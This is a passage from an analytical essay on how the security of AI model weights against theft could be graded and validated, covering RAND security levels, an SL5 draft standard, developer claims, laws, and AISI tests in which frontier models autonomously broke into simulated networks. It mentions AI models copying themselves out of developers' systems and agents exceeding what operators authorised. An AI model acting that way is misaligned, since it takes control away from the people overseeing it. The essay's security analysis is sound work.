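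The choice of cases adds a further bias. Congressional committees and review boards investigate thefts that affect millions of people or embarrass a government. These thefts happen mostly at large organisations with valuable data, and such organisations have often been audited many times. Almost any of them will have some earlier certificate that looks mistaken in hindsight, and some earlier warning that seems to have predicted the theft.

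### Why a particular grade missed a particular weakness

Investigations can explain each miss. The reasons in these cases fall into four groups, though one breach can involve several.

| Reason | Example | What might have revealed the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope | Target's contractor portal | Tracing every route to the card data |
| Known but unfixed | OPM's log-ins and overdue repairs | Publishing the age and severity of open findings with the score |
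| Inherited from a supplier | Microsoft's signing key | Examining what the supplier's service depends on |
| Never tested | OPM servers that its scans left out | Finding every server and trying to break in |

Organisations often believe they have tested something when they haven't. OPM staff told the inspectors that they scanned all servers for vulnerabilities every month. The inspectors confirmed that the agency owned the scanning tools and used them regularly, but found that some scans did not work because the tools lacked the right log-in details, and that staff had left out some servers. OPM did not have a complete list of its servers, so nobody could say how many had been left out. The inspectors wrote that it had been over eight years since all of OPM's systems had gone through adequate security tests in the same year.

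Target's missed alerts probably belong in this group too. Target commissioned outside security assessments, but probably only a staged intrusion like CISA's would have tested whether anyone acted on the alerts.

A stricter assessor would help with some of these problems more than others. At OPM, inspectors had been reporting the missing card log-ins since 2012, so looking harder would have added little. The agency needed a reason to act on the findings. Esser thought the authorisations were late partly because the officials responsible for the systems faced no consequences, and his office recommended making compliance part of their performance standards. At Target, a stricter check of the same 300 requirements might have caught the default account, if there was one. It would still have left out the contractor's portal unless the assessor had also questioned the boundary.

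## Security levels and audits proposed for AI model weights

The assessors at OPM and Target worked from lists of requirements that did not specify an attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) instead sorts potential thieves into five classes, estimates what each could do, and describes what an AI developer would need to keep each class out.

RAND focused on weights because they are valuable and easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. The computing to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but anyone who stole a finished model could run it for less than a cent per 750 words or so. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing someone copying them, and few employees need to read them directly. A model's basic design is harder to guard because an engineer can memorize it.

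### How RAND built its levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. An attack made the list if RAND found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to secret cases. Some of the attacks are mundane, such as the one on the password company LastPass, where intruders got in through an employee's home computer running media software with a flaw that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Security audits rarely cover others, such as an armed break-in.

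The experts agreed much more about some of these attacks than about others:

| Kind of attack | Number | Experts' views on feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software, stealing log-in details, and defeating or avoiding access controls | 15 | Little variation |
| Attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers | 5 | Agreement that the feasibility is very uncertain |
| Eavesdropping, physical entry, tampering by suppliers, and bribing or planting staff | 18 | Wide variation |

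Experts differed widely on nearly half the attacks on the list, and most of those are methods one would expect a foreign intelligence service to use.

RAND defines each Security Level by the class of attacker that a system should withstand. For each level, it gives a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures it estimates a system would need. Each benchmark includes all the measures for the levels below it.

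| Level | Attackers | What the system should do | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Likely stop them | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Likely stop most attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Likely stop them | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
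| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Likely stop most operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | "Plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels. Even a developer that did everything on RAND's list would have only a plausible claim to be safe from the strongest attackers.

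To link measures to levels, RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The experts had to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences, and consider whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, if an attack scored 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 for the five classes, the defence would belong in SL3, because the third class, criminal syndicates and insiders, is the weakest with a score above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and more than 1 for at least one of the two state classes, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

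The published scores are less exact than this rule suggests. Some experts gave only ranges or comments, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. RAND also adjusted the benchmarks through further rounds of consultation, because it wanted several layers of defence in case one failed.

Of the 32 experts interviewed, 14 worked for frontier AI companies. They know better than most what a developer can realistically do, but their employers would have to pay for the measures the levels require. Another six were government security specialists, who presumably know the most about state attackers.

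The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, in which case developers would spend a great deal on SL4 and SL5 for nothing. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, which would make any SL5 certificate false. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said weights can't be secure unless that number is cut drastically, for example to a few dozen, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

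RAND suspects that its estimates understate the threat. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What a Security Level claims

An inspector general's Level 4 describes how well an agency runs its security programme, whereas SL4 is defined by the attackers that the weights should be safe from. A developer that carefully measures how well all its policies perform, but lets 2,000 employees copy the weights, might therefore earn a Level 4 and still fall short of SL3.

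RAND's levels also avoid the problem with averages, because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A thief can target whichever copy of the weights is least secure.

In practice, an assessor awarding SL4 would check whether the developer has each measure in the benchmark, much as in any other audit, because the assessor can't have a state-backed hacking group attack the developer as a test. The grade would still be defined by the attacker it is meant to stop, but the evidence for it would be a list of controls and the opinion of RAND's experts that those controls are enough.

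RAND writes that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform the decisions of security teams. It does think that a benchmark can show whether a developer consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level. That seems right, and it makes the benchmarks more useful for rejecting a developer's claim to have reached a level than for confirming it. A developer that lacks half of the SL3 measures probably isn't at SL3, but one that has them all may still have a weakness that the benchmarks don't cover.

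Some of the measures are existing standards. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, the standard against which MORSECORP gave itself an inflated score, and SL4 includes the FedRAMP standard for high-impact cloud systems. If a developer assesses its own compliance with these standards, its Security Level will be no more reliable than that assessment.

The benchmarks include test attacks as well as documents. From SL3 up, an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code should try to break in and test what an insider could do. SL4 adds automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. RAND's overview of the levels lists these tests as measures to carry out but does not specify a result that a developer must achieve.

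The levels also don't specify how many attacks a system has to survive. Suppose a system stops 90% of operations by a certain class of attacker, which surely counts as "most". If it faces ten such operations a year and their outcomes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 - 0.9¹⁰). RAND makes the same point about its feasibility scores, which describe a single operation. Two developers could therefore have the same Security Level, while the one whose model is attacked more often is much more likely to lose its weights.

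### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve because some of the necessary technology did not exist. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit organisation founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft of a standard, version 0.1. It describes the attacker in more detail than most standards do, as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state.

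The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of controls that high-security organisations commonly use. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds details for a particular purpose. For example, NIST tells organisations to prevent data from leaving without authorisation, and the overlay requires developers to do this for model weights by physically limiting outgoing data.

The 43 controls fall into ten of NIST's families, three of which have only one control each.

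| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | 11 | Two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites |
| Supply chain | 9 | Inspecting important hardware for tampering |
| Buying and developing systems | 5 | Agreeing security features with chip makers before they finish the design |
| System integrity | 5 | AI chips that run only approved code |
| Access control | 4 | Two people to authorise operations on the weights |
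| Physical protection | 3 | Double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee |
| Personnel | 3 | Screening the most trusted staff again every 13 months |
| Three other families | 3 | A programme to detect malicious insiders |

Ten of the 43 mostly refer the reader to NIST's existing guidance on supply chains. The draft has a section on buildings, based on US rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. It bans windows unless safety codes require them and calls for shielding to block radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing.

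The limit on outgoing data is probably the most distinctive requirement. Thiergart and colleagues want to keep the weights in an isolated enclave whose hardware lets data out only slowly. The model's answers are small enough to get out at that rate, but the weights are so large that stealing them would take a long time. At 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 116 days to leave, even if the thief used the whole connection unnoticed. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would take more than three years. A developer would have to allow for compression, since a thief who shrank the weights to a quarter of their size would need a quarter of the time. The draft does not set a figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model.

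This control is easier to grade than staff reporting of suspicious behaviour, because an auditor can measure how fast data leaves an enclave but has to rely on interviews and records to assess reporting. The draft also requires AI chips that can prove cryptographically which software they are running. An outside assessor could in principle check that proof without trusting the developer's staff.

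However, developers can't yet buy everything they would need. Thiergart and colleagues say that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the separation between the AI chip's memory and the rest of the computer still depends on another processor. Commercial chip makers also tend not to promise protection against physical attacks on the chip. New security features take years to design, so this version covers only what developers have to plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

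A company that met all 43 requirements would therefore not be at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues write that most of the controls in existing high-security standards are also necessary, and they plan to build the complete version on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information. They leave some difficult questions open, such as whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out foreign agents without the information available to a government.

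The draft also does not provide for an independent assessor to certify a building. The government normally approves rooms for classified information, but under the draft the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would give the approval. An appendix includes the question of whether such self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance". The experience with defence contractors gives good reason to doubt that it does. The developer also decides which of its models need SL5 protection, so two companies could both claim to meet the standard even if one covered all its best models and the other covered a single model.

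The draft is broader than RAND's original levels because it covers sabotage as well as theft, and research and software as well as weights. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's computers as a kind of insider, though it has no measures specifically for this yet.

NIST is also developing overlays for AI systems. They are voluntary and start from a much lower level of protection. In a January draft for AI systems that make predictions, NIST (2026) assumes that a breach would have a moderate impact. An organisation could follow the draft fully and still have little protection against a determined state.

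### When the secret is an idea

Limiting outgoing data does little to protect an idea that an employee can explain in conversation. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how developers could protect the techniques that make their models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months, so a rival that stole two years of progress could need only an eighth as much computing.

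They list 44 ways to steal such insights and define five insight security levels, which use the same five classes of attacker. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge among staff so that few people know a whole method. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations. These restrictions would probably harm ordinary research more than securing weights, because researchers have to talk to one another.

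A developer can have different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Saying only that a company "is at level 4" is therefore ambiguous. Their report, like RAND's first, is meant to describe what protection would take, and leaves developers to decide how much they need.

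### What developers claim

AI developers mostly judge the security of their own model weights. Anthropic has published more about this than many companies, and its documents show what readers can and cannot learn from such claims.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put its ASL-3 Standard into effect, including measures to protect model weights from non-state attackers. The measures included limits on outgoing data, control over which software staff can run on their computers, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. The data limits resemble a measure in RAND's SL4 benchmark and the two-person rule resembles one in SL3, so the list doesn't place Anthropic at a particular level. The list is also too general to show how well the measures work. For example, the data limits could be enforced by hardware or by software, and hardware limits are much harder to get around.

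Anthropic's standard at that time left out sophisticated insiders, whom RAND's SL3 includes. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company's 2026 policy requires protection against insiders. He adds that Anthropic recommends the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. That is a recommendation about what developers should achieve, not a claim that Anthropic has achieved it.

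The policy also introduced regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has an appendix on weight security that gives an overview and lists notable controls. The report also shows that a full assessment would have to cover many places. Anthropic offers some of its models through its own services and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A version for national security work runs in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret data, where users need a clearance and must work from accredited networks. The government's rules for those clouds may well provide strong protection, but they don't cover copies of a model elsewhere.

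Other developers also name attackers, or at least set security goals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends protection "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, from SL2 for some dangerous capabilities to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI aims to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists security controls for its more dangerous models, including regular checks by third-party auditors. These documents are mainly plans, so an outsider can use them to ask whether a company kept its commitments, but not to find out how hard its weights would be to steal.

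Many AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also have ordinary security credentials such as SOC 2 reports. A customer may reasonably want to see one before uploading confidential files, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model, for the same reason that Target's payment-card certificate was weak evidence about the security of its contractor portal.

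### What outsiders have checked

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the best-documented outside review of an Anthropic risk report, examined the company's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It did not cover weight security. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, received non-public material from Anthropic for the review and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

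This is encouraging in one respect, since Anthropic gave confidential material to a reviewer who then disagreed with it. But METR was assessing an argument about what AI models might do. A reviewer would need to see the design of the defences to assess weight security in the same way, and would also need permission to try to take the weights, or a harmless file of the same size, to test it.

A change to Anthropic's policy could make such reviews more common. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic selects the reviewers and the trust has to approve them. This is better than letting the company choose alone, but less independent than assigning reviewers at random, as in the Gujarat experiment.

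The trust did not use this power for the next report, which came out in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* lists an external review first among the things that would settle the questions the report raises. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi thinks the trust should at least request one next time.

The August report also gives a good reason for outsiders to check a developer's safeguards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These filters guard against misuse and do not protect the weights, but the company evidently believed for months that a safeguard was working when it wasn't, much as OPM's staff believed they were scanning all their servers. Anthropic deserves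 credit for publishing the failure, which it did partly to prompt other developers to look for similar ones, according to The Next Web.

No leading developer appears to have published an outside assessor's finding that its weights meet a particular RAND level. Companies may have commissioned tests that they keep secret, and they have good reasons not to describe their weaknesses publicly. But they could publish a summary of who did the test, how long it lasted, which systems it covered and whether the testers reached the weights. CISA has published much more detail about its own red-team exercises without naming the organisations it attacked.

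### Experts' estimates

Independent estimates of the levels developers have reached are rare and vague. In 2024, many of RAND's experts believed that many organisations, including some outside AI, had already implemented a good part of the measures for the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower insight levels. Neither report includes a graded inspection of a company.

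RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and the task force's 2026 draft was still aiming for 2028 or 2029. A developer that claimed full SL5 protection today would therefore need unusually good evidence. There is much more room for disagreement about SL3 and SL4. In the interviews, experts disagreed about what those levels require, so two well-informed people could rate the same company one level apart.

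### What laws and agreements require

A government can require a developer to describe its security, have it audited, or reach a set level of protection. Most existing rules rely on the developer's description.

The European Union goes furthest towards requiring protection. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law doesn't define "adequate", but developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Each company that signs the code must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version dropped it.

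The code also lists security measures, including outside reviews and red-team exercises, but a developer may substitute others that serve the same purpose. A template that METR (2025) based on the code covers independent external assessors in its part on monitoring models after release, not in its part on security. A company could therefore truthfully say that independent assessors had examined its model even if none of them had looked at how the company protects the weights.

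The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and issued requests for information that month. Such requests can produce documents that the public never sees, which makes them more informative than company websites, but they involve no testing. The AI Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which could eventually produce better evidence.

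California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The law requires neither an outside audit nor a particular level of protection, so a company can comply by setting modest goals and meeting them. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so the state's figures might omit a case in which a spy copied a model and used it quietly.

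Two other California bills would regulate those who certify or audit AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would allow the state to approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. Developers would choose whether to apply and to which body, so the state would have to watch for lenient certifiers. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it would not require developers to be audited.

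New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly audits from 2028. How much the audits reveal about weight security will depend on what the auditors examine. If they only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they can catch a company that promised two-person authorisation and never introduced it, but they would have no grounds to report weak security at a company that promised very little.

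The White House accord of September 2026 also covers an external auditor, along with internal controls and a committee of the company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and they include several of the companies whose weights a foreign government would most like to have. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could make a real difference if the companies let one try to steal the weights, but a company could also hire an auditor who only reads its policies.

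## Whether a grade for model weights could be validated

If an auditor tried to steal a developer's weights and failed, a real thief might still succeed. For ordinary organisations, researchers can investigate whether grades predict intrusion by comparing them with later breaches. They can hardly make this comparison for AI developers, but they could test developers more thoroughly than most other companies.

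### How far the evidence from other organisations carries over

The studies of commercial ratings needed many cases. Marsh McLennan used almost 16,000 company-years of insurance data to find that the worst-rated companies had 4.8 times the risk of the best-rated ones. Perhaps ten companies train models at the frontier, so a century of records on them would provide only about 1,000 company-years.

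Those records would probably also miss thefts. Many ordinary breaches are discovered because the thief does something noticeable, such as demanding a ransom or using stolen cards. Someone who copies a model leaves the original in place and can run the copy in private for years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND notes that most intrusions by state hackers and similar groups go undiscovered for years. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines hidden marks in the weights as one defence. These could help a developer recognise its own model later, though presumably only if the thief lets other people use it.

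Even the count of zero depends on the definition of theft. RAND says that at least one leading model, and arguably two, leaked irreversibly, and cites news reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. In both cases, people with permission to use the model apparently passed it on.

Existing studies are weakest on the thieves that developers worry about most. State spies rarely appear in breach databases, and SecurityScorecard's breach data excluded thefts by employees. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. This is an allegation, and it concerns conversations rather than weights, but no scan of the company's servers could have found such a device. A good outside-in rating is therefore little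 evidence that a company is protected against insiders.

A grade may also go out of date unusually fast. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company significantly restructured its internal research systems between July and November 2026. The Indian Express' sources say a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. These changes may well have made OpenAI harder to break into, but a grade from June would apply to systems that have since changed.

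In other ways, developers are easier to assess than ordinary companies. A retailer has customer records, emails and payment systems to protect, and an assessor must decide which matter. A test on weights has a clear outcome, because the file either got out or didn't. An assessor can also measure how long it would take to get the file out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme meant to make covertly copying weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

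Developers also have fewer places to guard than OPM, which did not have a complete list of its servers. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's own use, the public service, and the computers of other organisations that run it.

Frontier developers can afford tests. If one serious attempt to steal the weights cost $200,000 (an invented figure), 29 attempts would cost $5.8 million, about 7% of the reported cost of computing for GPT-4.

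The statistical methods therefore transfer badly to AI developers, while intrusion tests transfer fairly well, at least for attackers whom testers can imitate.

### What a record without thefts can support

Suppose ten developers go five years without a known theft, which makes 50 developer-years. If every developer has the same yearly risk p and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest risk that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is:

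p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 5.8% per developer. This is not very reassuring, because a thief who wants a frontier model may need to steal from only one developer. If each of the ten developers had a 5.8% risk, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of them lost its weights within a year.

The 6% limit also assumes that every theft becomes known. If only a certain share does, the limit is 5.8% divided by that share.

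| Share of thefts that become known | Highest yearly risk compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 5% | No limit |

In the last row, there would be an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of no known theft in 50 developer-years even if every developer lost its weights every year.

Delays in discovery also weaken the limit. If thefts take two years to discover, the last two of the five years provide no evidence. That leaves 30 developer-years, which are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 9.5%.

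All this concerns the average risk. Showing that developers with better grades suffer fewer thefts is harder, and impossible while no thefts are known. Suppose half of the developers have a good grade and half a bad one. If one theft came to light, there would be a 50% chance that the victim had a bad grade even if grades were unrelated to risk. It would take five thefts, all from developers with bad grades, to bring the probability of such a result by chance down to 3%.

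Investigators could still learn a lot about a particular certificate from one theft, provided they find out who did it. If a criminal gang stole weights from a developer certified at SL3, the theft would be evidence against the certificate but not proof, since SL3 means only that such attackers will likely fail. If a foreign intelligence service stole them, the certificate could still be accurate.

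### What failed attacks can support

The same formula applies to intrusion tests. If ten independent attempts to steal the weights all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). After a single failed attempt, it could be as high as 95%. A developer that hires one red team a year and keeps it out therefore learns very little about its chances against the next one.

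The limit also depends on the ten attempts being independent. A team that returns with the same tools and ideas will tend to fail for the same reasons. If its ten attempts are equivalent to only two independent ones, the limit rises to 78%.

Repeated attempts would also take a long time. If each takes 90 days, ten in a row take about two and a half years, and by then the developer may have rebuilt the systems that the first team attacked. Several teams could work at the same time, but defenders who catch one will probably be more alert to the others.

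Unlike breach records, tests could give a developer evidence within a year that a skilled criminal group would usually fail to steal its weights, and the developer wouldn't have to assume that every theft becomes known. Neither tests nor breach records help much with the most capable states, because commercial testers can't reproduce their methods and a successful theft might never appear in the records.

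### Why better attackers make a grade expire

A test result holds for attackers as they were on the day of the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has shown how quickly attackers with access to the latest models might improve. In its tests, models attack simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, without human help.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the early results on this range, and AISI later published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on a much harder range.

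| Range | Defences | Active defenders | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | None | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10. GPT-5.5: 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | None | Newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong | None, only automated protection | GPT-5.6 Sol: none. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed. GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

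Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no deliberate way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no log-in details, and had to gain control of the research domain.

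GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If we apply the arithmetic for failed attacks to successful ones, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% on this network. All twelve runs attacked the same network, so they don't show what share of other networks the model could break into.

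There are good reasons not to read the result as a forecast for a real developer. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and turned off one of Windows' own protections, and the systems lacked the latest updates. Above all, nobody was watching the network. A developer with an alert security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the typical attack. (CISA's red teams have gone unnoticed for months at organisations that did have defenders, so a team's existence is no guarantee.)

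The models also had more access at the start than AISI had intended, because a misconfigured router let them pose as machines inside the network. This makes their success less impressive. It also suggests that a grade could miss a serious mistake, since this one got through even though specialists spent five months on a small network and a national authority helped to review the design. An assessor of a real company's network has a much larger system to examine and usually less time.

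Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the results should not count as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which in effect means that an analysis expires after about a year.

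A grade can thus become wrong even if nothing changes at the graded organisation. RAND's estimates of what each class of attacker can do date from 2024. If amateurs can now buy skills that used to require a professional, controls that once stopped amateurs may no longer stop them. AISI's results suggest that openly available models lag the frontier by four to six months, so Haigh expects models with skills like Astra's to be openly available during 2027. Users could then remove any safeguards from those models.

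In about eight months, the best results on AISI's ranges went from succeeding in a minority of runs on a weak network to succeeding in every run on a strong one. Defences may take longer than that to build. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against 31 methods of attack, for developers to introduce step by step within six to twelve months.

It is hard to say in advance how long a grade should last. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Anyone setting an expiry date must make a similar prediction, and AISI is probably as well placed as anybody to make one.

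However, the same models could make tests much cheaper. At $168 a run, 299 attempts would cost about $50,000 in model usage, and if all of them failed, the success rate would probably be below 1%. That limit would apply only to this model with these tools, and runs by one model are far from independent. The result would still be useful, since thieves can run the same model. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its research systems to see whether they can reach the internet or get past security boundaries.

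Running an attacking model close to real weights has its own risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. These were failures of containment and are not evidence that anyone stole weights.

### Designs for a more valid grade

Several changes could make a grade for model weights more informative than a list of controls. They address different weaknesses, so a good scheme would probably combine them.

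| Design | What it would add | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attacker and budget | A claim that a test can contradict | Agreeing on what a given budget buys |
| Repeated attempts to steal a decoy file | An estimated success rate | Money and months of work for each attempt |
| Structured safety argument | A check on whether the evidence supports the claim | Expert time, and slower releases |
| Auditors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays | Less reason to be lenient | A central fund and a body to run it |
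| Expiry dates | Protection against outdated grades | Repeating the assessment |
| Confidential incident reports | More events to compare with grades | A secure office, and legal protection for companies that report |

A certificate might state that the weights would withstand six skilled people with $1 million, six months and one employee's log-in details. Testers could try to prove it wrong. But money is a poor measure of what a state can do. RAND points out that a state can reuse an attack it has already developed for much less than a newcomer would spend developing it. The same sum also buys more every year. A budget of $10,000 would pay for 23 median runs of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, and for 59 of Astra's successor, so the certificate would also have to name the tools and the date.

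**A decoy file.** Testers can't safely steal the real weights, but they could try to steal a harmless file that the developer stores, guards and monitors in the same way. The file should be about as large as the weights and no easier to compress. A decoy can also catch real thieves, because nobody has a legitimate reason to copy it. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes traps of this kind.

The main objection is that a developer may guard the decoy better than the real weights, or guard one copy well and leave another exposed. The assessor should therefore choose where to put the decoy, without telling the defenders. Size is also a practical problem, because if the developer limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, stealing a full-sized decoy would take months, longer than most tests last. Stealing a ten-gigabyte decoy would take 28 hours, but a theft that short is easier to hide, so the test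 would make the defences look weaker than they are.

Private testers would still be a poor substitute for a foreign intelligence service. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using physical intrusion, unknown software flaws and insiders' log-in details. Four failed attempts in a year would be compatible with a success rate of up to 53%, but they would resemble a foreign intelligence service's attacks much more closely than private tests would. The agencies might object that every exercise could expose methods they want to use elsewhere.

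In a structured safety argument, the developer starts from a claim, for example that a criminal group has less than a 2% chance of copying the weights within a year. The developer breaks this into smaller claims about each copy of the weights and each route an intruder could take, and gives evidence for each claim. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest step. OpenAI has introduced such arguments, known as safety cases, for training and releasing its models, and acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow down releases.

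A persuasive argument can rest on a false assumption. Suppose three layers of defence each stop 90% of attackers. If the layers are independent, only 0.1% of attackers get through all three. But if 5% of attackers can steal an administrator's account that opens every layer, about 5.1% get through, roughly fifty times as many. A reviewer who overlooks that account would approve the argument. The method therefore works best alongside test attacks by people who haven't read the developer's reasoning.

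As in the Gujarat experiment, someone other than the developer would choose the auditor and pay them from a central fund, to which all developers could contribute. It may be hard to find enough qualified independent auditors, because many of the experts who understand these systems work for the developers.

A more serious objection is that auditors gain sensitive access. They learn where the weights are and which defences are weak, so a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit an auditor than an employee. Intruders can also exploit access left over from an assessment, as CISA's red team did. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and leaving their notes there. They can check who has permission to read the weights without having that permission themselves. But if one firm audits every developer, an intruder in that firm could learn about the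 weaknesses of all of them.

A certificate could lapse after six months, or earlier if a new model solves a range that AISI had expected to remain unsolved. But short periods encourage shallow assessments. Ten 90-day tests fit into six months only if five teams work at once. A sensible compromise might be to repeat cheap automated attacks every month and run expensive human ones only after major changes to the developer's systems.

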